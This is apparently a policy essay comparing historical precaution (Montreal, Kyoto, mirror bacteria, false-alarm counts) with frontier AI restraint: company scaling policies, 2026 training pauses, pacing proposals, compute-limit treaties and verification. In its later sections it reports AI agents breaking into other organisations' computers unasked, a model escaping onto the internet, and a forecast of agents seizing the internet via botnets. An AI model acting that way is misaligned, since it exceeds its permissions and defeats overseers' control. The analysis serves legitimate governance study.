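Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrial countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gases. Ozone depletion and climate change look very similar because in both cases long-lived gases from many countries cause the harm, no country can solve the problem alone, and rich countries released most of the gases. By the time of the dispute over Kyoto, scientists broadly agreed that the climate hazard existed but were much less sure of its size. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate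 Change projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by the end of the century.

The Kyoto Protocol's expected costs were very different from the Montreal Protocol's. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein puts the cost of Kyoto to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion, in 1990 dollars. For the world, he gives costs of $338 billion and benefits of $96 billion. The benefits were small because the treaty was expected to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It exempted developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest, and asked industrial countries to cut theirs only slightly below 1990 levels.

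The US Senate, which had backed strong action on ozone in 1987, voted 95 to 0 ten years later against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol had no equivalent of Montreal's trade restrictions. Some governments that accepted targets gave up very little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70 per cent of that, and it stood to earn money by selling the difference.

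Sunstein also points out that European governments had called the ozone science speculative but pressed for action on the climate, while the United States did the reverse. This makes it hard to explain either case by saying that some nations are more cautious than others.

Magraw (2008), the head of an environmental law group, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The first objection does little to weaken Sunstein's explanation, which is about what American politicians believed a treaty would cost, whether or not they were right. Sunstein accepts that the figures are disputed, and cites a British government review that put the eventual losses from climate change at 5 to 20 per cent of the world's output. The second objection is important because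 governments could list eight ozone-depleting chemicals and the few companies that made most of them, but nobody could write such a list for activities that burn fossil fuels.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, thinks the public noticed the same difference. In *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't* (Moseman, 2010), he says that people did not feel threatened over ozone because "no one was telling them to radically change their way of life". He was looking back after twenty-five years, but his view fits the early fall in American demand for spray cans.

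The Kyoto Protocol had a stated mechanism, eminent scientists in favour and regular meetings to review progress. It lacked a low expected cost, a short list of activities to stop and a choke point. Better evidence that the hazard existed did not make up for what was missing.

### Warnings that people ignored

For most of the hazards that the European Environment Agency has studied, somebody gave an early warning but nobody took preventive action. Asbestos is a particularly bad example, because workers went on breathing the dust long after researchers knew the dangers. A mechanism, a named hazard and a known remedy are therefore probably not enough to bring about precaution.

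The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the resistance to precaution to vested interests that see short-term costs. It also blames scientists who are too attached to established theories and wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, add reasons why a regulator might prefer not to find a problem. Once an agency admits that a hazard exists, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not do so sooner. The solution often conflicts with other aims, such as economic growth, and the affected companies may accuse the agency of causing hysteria.

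Both successful cases of precaution got around some of these obstacles. The biologists warned about their own work, so they did not have to persuade a reluctant regulator first. In the United States, a lawsuit forced the EPA to act on CFCs.

The agency's collection also has a selection bias. It mostly contains warnings that turned out to be right, because ignoring a wrong warning harms no one and few historians study it. The cases therefore show that some conditions are not sufficient for precaution, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how many of the warnings it receives deserve action.

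### Mirror-image bacteria

The recent campaign against mirror-image bacteria is a better test in one respect, because nobody knows yet how it will end. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their important sugars are right-handed. Chemists have made mirror versions of individual molecules for decades, partly because they last longer in the body and could make good drugs. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell built from such molecules.

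In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium, and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. If one escaped from a laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants. It could use fewer nutrients, but the scientists thought that a sufficiently robust strain could survive anyway. They estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

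The case of mirror organisms resembles the biologists' letter of 1974 in several ways. The concern is about a specific mechanism of harm, and the remedy is not to create the organisms. Several of the scientists had regarded creating them as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the risks. Researchers would seem to give up little, because they could continue to make useful mirror molecules. Research funders and companies that supply synthetic DNA might also be able to block the work.

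Institutions have responded fairly quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. ECOticias names two of them, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, and says that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing" because laboratories had already built some of the parts. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties alongside other measures, because laws and treaties take so long. The most recent meeting was an international conference at the National University of Singapore on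 28 September 2026, reported in KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) says that some researchers doubt the wisdom of calling for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible. KZ24 reports that British government advisers have noted that the unusual structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Scientists also disagree about where restrictions should begin. *Mirror Life* cites a *Nature* commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, and a news article on how to restrict it.

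The sceptics have a point that premature rules could delay drugs without stopping anyone from making the bacteria. But by the time somebody can make them, careers and investments would depend on the work, and restraint would be harder.

The campaign has not yet shown that people will hold back, because nobody can yet do what it asks them not to do. The scientists who wrote the warning do not believe that anyone is trying. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory that got close and still stopped. A moratorium would also be harder to lift than the one in 1974. Biologists could test recombinant bacteria on mice, but the most direct test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. The higher threshold from the earlier calculation probably applies, so the case for a ban depends on the harm being extremely large.

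The scientists behind the warning have also done much to shape the discussion. They organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. This resembles the arrangement that critics of Asilomar objected to, although the workshop's programme was wider than Asilomar's in 1975 because it covered benefits and governance as well as risks.

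### How often is precaution a false alarm?

A fair test should also include restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary. The editors of the European Environment Agency's first volume asked industry representatives for examples and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later found 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation or a false alarm by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

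Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk threatened to increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were all American: a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a plant disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

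The count suggests that critics of regulation often choose poor examples. It does not show that fewer than 5 per cent of precautionary measures are mistakes, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, not a sample of regulations. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had restricted them all, false alarms would outnumber real risks. The classification rules also favour regulation, because a risk counts as real even if it is much smaller than people feared. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests showed no known harm. Hansen and Tickner admit that judging whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective, but excessive regulation is what many of the critics were complaining about.

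The NIH's rules for recombinant DNA are not among the 88. The strictest rules for ordinary experiments with K-12 would arguably qualify, since later evidence made the feared harm look very unlikely, although one could object that the NIH was acting as a funder and not as a regulator, or that the prohibitions on dangerous organisms were sensible. A search that missed such a famous candidate has probably missed others. Ozone depletion is among the 88 because a book published in 1994 had called it a false alarm, but it is one of the 28 real risks.

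The swine flu campaign shows how precaution can go wrong. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and its timing fitted three popular theories about when epidemics occur. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time the programme ended, and some died as a result of the vaccine.

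One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The head of the disease control agency and some colleagues rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, since most of the vaccine in 1957 had arrived after the outbreaks began. But stockpiling would have let the government change its mind before giving people injections that couldn't be undone. Of the four false alarms, swine flu and the extra maize involved doing something new as a precaution rather than holding back, so they are weaker evidence of the harm a temporary halt can do.

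### Which conditions look necessary?

Any answer is tentative because there are so few cases. Precaution before proof probably requires a specific mechanism of harm. The biologists, the governments at Montreal and the opponents of mirror bacteria could all explain how the damage would happen, and without such an explanation nobody can say which acts to stop. Those acts also seem to need a narrow definition, so that people can continue with everything else and others can see whether they are complying.

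The evidence is strongest for a bearable cost, because cost varied while the science stayed the same. The United States banned CFC spray cans and Britain refused to, although both had the same research, and Britain had much more to lose in exports. This reasoning could be circular, since any cost is easy to call bearable once people have accepted it. But DuPont and the EPA had estimated the costs before the Montreal Protocol, as Nordhaus and Boyer had for Kyoto before President Bush rejected it in 2001. The cost that seems to matter is the one that those who could block the restriction expect to bear at the time.

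A restriction also has to reach most of the people who could cause the harm, which is easier when there are few of them. In 1974, reputation was enough to sustain a short halt without enforcement in the United States, so a short halt does not require a formal choke point. Restrictions that last for years may require one, since both the NIH guidelines and the Montreal Protocol relied on one.

The remaining conditions seem helpful, but most don't seem necessary. A ready substitute makes agreement easier, but governments agreed to cut CFCs before refrigerator makers had one. The threat of worse regulation strongly influenced DuPont but had very little effect on the biologists who signed the 1974 letter. Congress and the EPA acted on spray cans without industry support, while DuPont was still attacking the theory. Respected scientists are harder to do without, since they are usually the only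 people who can identify a hazard before it hurts anyone.

Built-in review probably makes a restriction easier to accept, but it matters more for whether the restriction is a good idea. By Berg's account, most signatories of the 1974 letter expected no harm. They could still reasonably ask for a halt of a few months, but a permanent ban would have needed a much more likely or far worse hazard to justify it.

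## Has frontier AI been restricted before its dangers were proven?

AI companies have restricted the use of some frontier models before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous, but they have been much slower to restrict development. Most of the training pauses of 2026 came after the companies' own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The main laws require companies to test and report, but do not limit how capable a model they may train.

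### Two early appeals

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre that the biologists had used. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, the institute asked participants for their views beforehand, drafted a list of points, and kept only those that 90 per cent of the scientists at the meeting accepted.

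The 23 Asilomar AI principles are reprinted in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019). The first is that researchers should aim to create beneficial intelligence, and the second is that investment in AI should come with money for research on keeping it beneficial. Another is that systems designed to improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Unlike the biologists' letter of 1974, the principles don't name any experiments to put off. A researcher could endorse all 23 and carry on as before, which is probably one reason so many people agreed to them.

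The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much more specific, calling on companies to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request did not cover other AI research or systems already on sale, and concerned very few companies. In these respects the letter closely resembled the one from 1974.

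More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to what governments had done since: hearings in Congress, emergency meetings called by the White House, and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had come out four months before it and politicians were already paying attention.

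Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the companies were right to ignore the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

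Amodei runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, but he has a point, since a pause does little good if nobody learns or prepares anything during it. But the biologists could not study dangerous recombinant organisms in 1974 either, because they had not made any, and they used the time to work out safety rules. The 2023 letter proposed using its six-month pause in the same way.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

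In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards the company would need for a model that had them. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model's abilities in areas such as biology as High or Critical.

These policies are precautionary because they depend on what a model can do in tests, so a company can restrict the model before anyone has used it to hurt people.

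The first version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

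Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The company requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model.

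The evidence was indirect. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. This was enough for Anthropic to say that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections, but it did not show that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

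When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that its existing policy required the higher level if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore bore the burden of proving that the model was safe, much as the Wingspread statement had recommended. But Anthropic also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results.

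The protections were fairly narrow. Separate AI models called classifiers check users' messages and Claude's answers, and block certain information, at first only about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of repeatedly getting round a model's restrictions. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because the weights are a very large file, this gives the company time to notice a theft.

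The protections required some extra computing, and the classifiers sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, which made it easier to justify acting on such weak evidence.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the class for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

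Its tests gave mixed results. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finding serious mistakes in laboratory instructions, but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it beat the average human score of 40 per cent, but so did much older models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, whereas the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

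OpenAI also asked seven experts to each spend a few hours with a version of the system that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the system's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months.

OpenAI offered little proof and argued instead from the trend. Its previous models had been "on the cusp" of the High class, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model into that class. This is sensible, since a company that compared each model only with the last one might never find a reason to act.

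The safeguards that followed included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then gave the same rationale, in nearly the same words, for the main reasoning model in GPT-5.

Outsiders could not easily check how much protection there was. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls that its own framework requires for a High model. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* could not tell, in the case of Claude Opus 4, how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached the ASL-3 threshold from one that it merely treated as if it had. This distinction matters if a company has made other promises about what it will do once a model actually reaches the threshold.

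Both decisions were clearly precautionary, because the companies admitted what they did not know and acted before anyone had shown the harm. But both released their models when they announced the safeguards, so their approach was closer to the containment rules of 1975, which let work go ahead, than to the halt of 1974.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that doesn't promise a pause. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt a model's training once the model became capable enough, unless the company was sure it was safe. The new policy allows a more flexible response. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

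The new version of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company no longer promises to hold back if it lacks a significant lead over them. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to keep what had worked in the old policy and be more open about its decisions. It must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, have outsiders review them.

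More openness is useful, but it does not replace a promise to stop. The change also shows that a voluntary threshold can guarantee little, because the company that made the promise could withdraw it when keeping it looked burdensome. Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times by the end of May.

### Pauses after incidents

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and one of OpenAI's models later got onto the internet without permission.

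OpenAI responded in the summer by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic then paused some of its own reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026). In September OpenAI began a second, broader pause that covered its most powerful models.

These pauses were a reaction to evidence. The companies stopped training only after agents had attacked outside computers, although many of the exercises in which this happened were meant to test for dangerous behaviour.

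The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it at the end of September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI acted early in the sense that the public had not yet used the model. But earlier models had already shown what such behaviour could lead to, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved a release over the same test results a year earlier.

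### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. He said the decision was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

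This is the best candidate so far for a restriction on development that came before proof. However, Amodei had explained in September that he now wanted the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. So an incident at a competitor, rather than a recent failure in the company's own laboratories, had helped to change the mind of Anthropic's leader.

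Whether this counts as precaution also depends on the harm in question. AI agents had already broken into computers, but the larger harm Amodei feared was still hypothetical. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

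That forecast is one person's judgement, and others could reasonably predict that the harm will come much later or be smaller. The reasoning is precautionary because it uses a small harm that has occurred as grounds for preventing a much larger one that has not. People know what caused the harm from the AI agents but not how much worse it could get, whereas in 1987 governments could see the ozone hole but did not yet know its cause.

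The delay is also limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company is moving more than 100 people to safety and related work, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also kept selling new models, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that it had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month.

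Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait restricts a specific activity, though it does not delay releases and is short compared with the months it takes to develop a new model.

### Letters, accords and laws

Each of these measures bound only the company that chose it. Several attempts to bind more than one company began in the summer and autumn of 2026.

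The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the early "Pacing the Frontier" letter as a call to prepare to slow down, a more modest request than that of the 2023 letter. Amodei took up the letter's phrase in his September essay and proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training.

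The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsements are easy to give, however, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is fair, though a self-interested proposal can still be a good one.

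Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the labs for admitting evaluators but says the evaluators have not been given the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Governments came in later in September. The table sets out what the main collective steps ask for and whether they limit development.

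| Step | Legally binding? | What it asks for | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | Preparing to slow down | None yet |
| Amodei's September essay | No | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on pace | Proposed only |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Internal controls and outside auditors | None |
| US–China channel | No | Telling each other about AI incidents | None |
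| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published safety framework; incident reports | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models | No cap on training, but officials can restrict sales in the EU |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes the accord because it supports steps similar to Amodei's own, and also welcomes the channel to China. But the accord is not legally binding on the companies that signed it. The channel works only after something has gone wrong, when it may help each government learn of the accident sooner.

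The laws are stronger, and they are modestly precautionary. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computing. The developer then has duties even if the model has never hurt anyone.

GovAI reports that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the EU and California laws and for New York's RAISE Act, so voluntary precaution did lead to some binding rules. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but they write it themselves, so the duty is only as strict as the document. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests that a company can run itself by a different document from the one it gives the state. A company might reasonably want to promise more than it is legally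 bound to do, but the state cannot enforce the additional promises.

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for something stricter. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) summarises his five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, and accept independent tests and embedded evaluators. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a model help build its successor without human involvement. Regulators could also stop a company from training or releasing a model above certain levels of capability if its safeguards were inadequate.

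On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither company wants a complete halt, which Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable". Congress had not adopted any of these proposals when they appeared, and control of Congress was due to change in January 2027. The proposed power to stop training resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, except that a law would also apply to its competitors.

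## Does frontier AI share the conditions of the two cases?

Amodei wants Congress to let regulators stop a company from training a model. For that to work, people would have to explain the harm, agree on which act to forbid, and get rival companies and governments to comply. The biologists of 1974 and the governments at Montreal managed this, but AI differs from both cases in important ways.

### Grace's comparison in 2015

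Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work when the dangers of AI still seemed remote. She had asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell which features made this work look unpromising to him. She then checked whether Asilomar had the same features, since they would be less discouraging if a successful effort had shared them.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
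| Novelty | New organisms, but fairly familiar hazards | Greater; existing policies did not obviously fit |
| Concern among eminent scientists | Strong, though some disagreed | More mixed; AI researchers rarely led |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative, and drew on several disciplines | Similar |
| Value of precautions if the danger is not real | Low, except for better laboratory practice | Some high, some low |
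| Chances to learn from mistakes | Few | Few |
| Time until the danger | Almost none | Usually fifteen years or more |

Grace thought the two cases differed most in timing. The worrying experiments were ready to begin, and she found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for distant dangers. The other big difference was that leading biologists had raised the alarm themselves.

Both differences have shrunk since. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the letter depends on the claim that companies are close to fully automating this research. People have also had more chances to learn from mistakes, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

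### Naming the harm and the act

Scenarios of an AI catastrophe used to be vague. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) judged that they lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear war scenarios.

That is less true now. The mechanism for biological weapons is simple. A model could give a novice knowledge that only experts have today. For loss of control, people have seen the first steps, in which AI agents broke into computers that nobody told them to attack. Nobody has seen the later steps, in which agents keep control despite attempts to stop them and then do enormous damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly distinguish risks that have already caused documented harm from others that are uncertain but could be severe. Frontier AI therefore has a stated mechanism,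 though scientists have tested much less of it than they had of the ozone theory by 1987.

It is harder to say which act to forbid with frontier AI than with CFCs. A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released, so governments could give it a weight based on that damage and count the tonnes. Regulators can count the computing that goes into a model, but they cannot tell much from it about what the model will do. Even the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), which discusses permits for computing, warns that "compute is not harm".

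The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's study, nevertheless limits computing in its draft of a treaty between the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft gives the limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Companies would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations. They could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, and at most 10²⁴ for any training. By 2025 companies had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations each, over ten times the draft's highest limit.

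The draft also covers any cluster of more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or their equivalent. Sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the absolute limit. Few such clusters could train a frontier model today, so the low chip threshold mainly guards against better methods and people pooling their chips.

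### Chips, data centres and copies

The chip supply is the best choke point. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only company that builds the machines TSMC uses. CFC production was never this concentrated. The most capable models also need huge data centres, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

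Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks these controls would achieve little because the chips are on open sale, researchers publish the main methods, and anyone with "a credit card and a cloud account" can train a capable model. That is true of modest models, but training a frontier model costs far more than a credit card would cover. Koonin's argument is stronger for models that have already been trained. A model's weights are a file that people can copy in seconds, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Closing a CFC factory stopped its output, but closing a data centre would not remove the copies that had already left it. In this respect a published model is more like a bacterium that has escaped and multiplied, although a large model still needs powerful chips to run.

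The choke point also weakens as AI development needs less computing. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over three years, and could then fall under a fixed limit that once ruled it out. To address this, MIRI's draft would let officials update the limits and would restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods.

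A ban on ideas would be much harder to enforce than a ban on eight chemicals. According to Vermeer, US export restrictions on encryption software probably slowed its spread, but people who badly wanted strong encryption got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign ones.

China is also trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the country is developing everything from chips to models and applications. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to limit Chinese AI by withholding chips, and controls on chips will need China's consent.

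### What restraint would cost

DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on. DuPont also expected to sell customers a substitute at several times the price, and AI has no obvious equivalent. MIRI's draft would allow narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. These could meet some of the demand for frontier AI, but much of a general-purpose model's value comes from the same broad abilities that make it worrying.

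The companies' customers would object as well. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to oppose restraint because they would give up better diagnoses and higher productivity. Governments would also have a stronger reason to cheat on an agreement than they had with CFCs, because they would worry about falling behind in military power.

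These losses depend on how long the restriction lasts and what it covers. If companies delayed larger models for six months, doctors could keep using the ones they have. Koonin's argument is strongest against a restriction with no end date, because the lost improvements would add up every year.

The companies do share one of DuPont's motives. DuPont preferred a treaty to American rules that would not have bound its foreign competitors, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want limits that also bind their rivals. A company that stops alone may lose its customers, but if all stop together, each roughly keeps its place. Shared limits therefore make restraint less damaging for the leading companies, though not for a smaller one that hopes to overtake them.

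### Could rival states check on each other?

Koonin's main objection is that nobody could verify a limit on AI development. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and fissile material, and instruments can detect a nuclear test. Even biological weapons leave some traces, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. But a data centre training a dangerous model looks from the outside like one forecasting the weather. He concludes that open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply.

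This is a good argument against relying on satellites, but inspectors could go inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, examines how they might do it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the study lists three tasks: locating the chips, checking that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying tests of the models.

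The draft treaty would have countries gather their AI chips into a small number of monitored sites. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each large training run, and either country could ask for an inspection at short notice. Officials could also limit how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs need fast connections between chips.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A Lawfare article that builds on research into verification agrees that it is possible, but "not trivial". The engineering may be easier than the politics, since each government would have to let its main rival into buildings where secret military work might also take place.

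The Montreal Protocol worked with much weaker checks, mainly countries' own reports. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* recounts that the Chinese companies using illegal CFC-11 openly told investigators it was in 70 per cent or more of certain insulating products. But scientists could detect the cheating by measuring the atmosphere, without anyone's permission, and the ozone layer could withstand a few years of it. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, an AI treaty would need checks that catch the first serious violation.

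Rivalry may be less intense than Koonin assumes. Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. If so, China would give up less by accepting a limit on the most capable models. But policymakers can change their goals, and China would still have to trust the United States to comply. IFP recommends that the American government use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement before either side commits to one.

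### How far do experts agree?

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report resembles the international ozone assessment of 1986, but the ozone scientists could tell negotiators roughly how much ozone each level of emissions would destroy. Nobody can give a similar figure for the harm from a given amount of AI training. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

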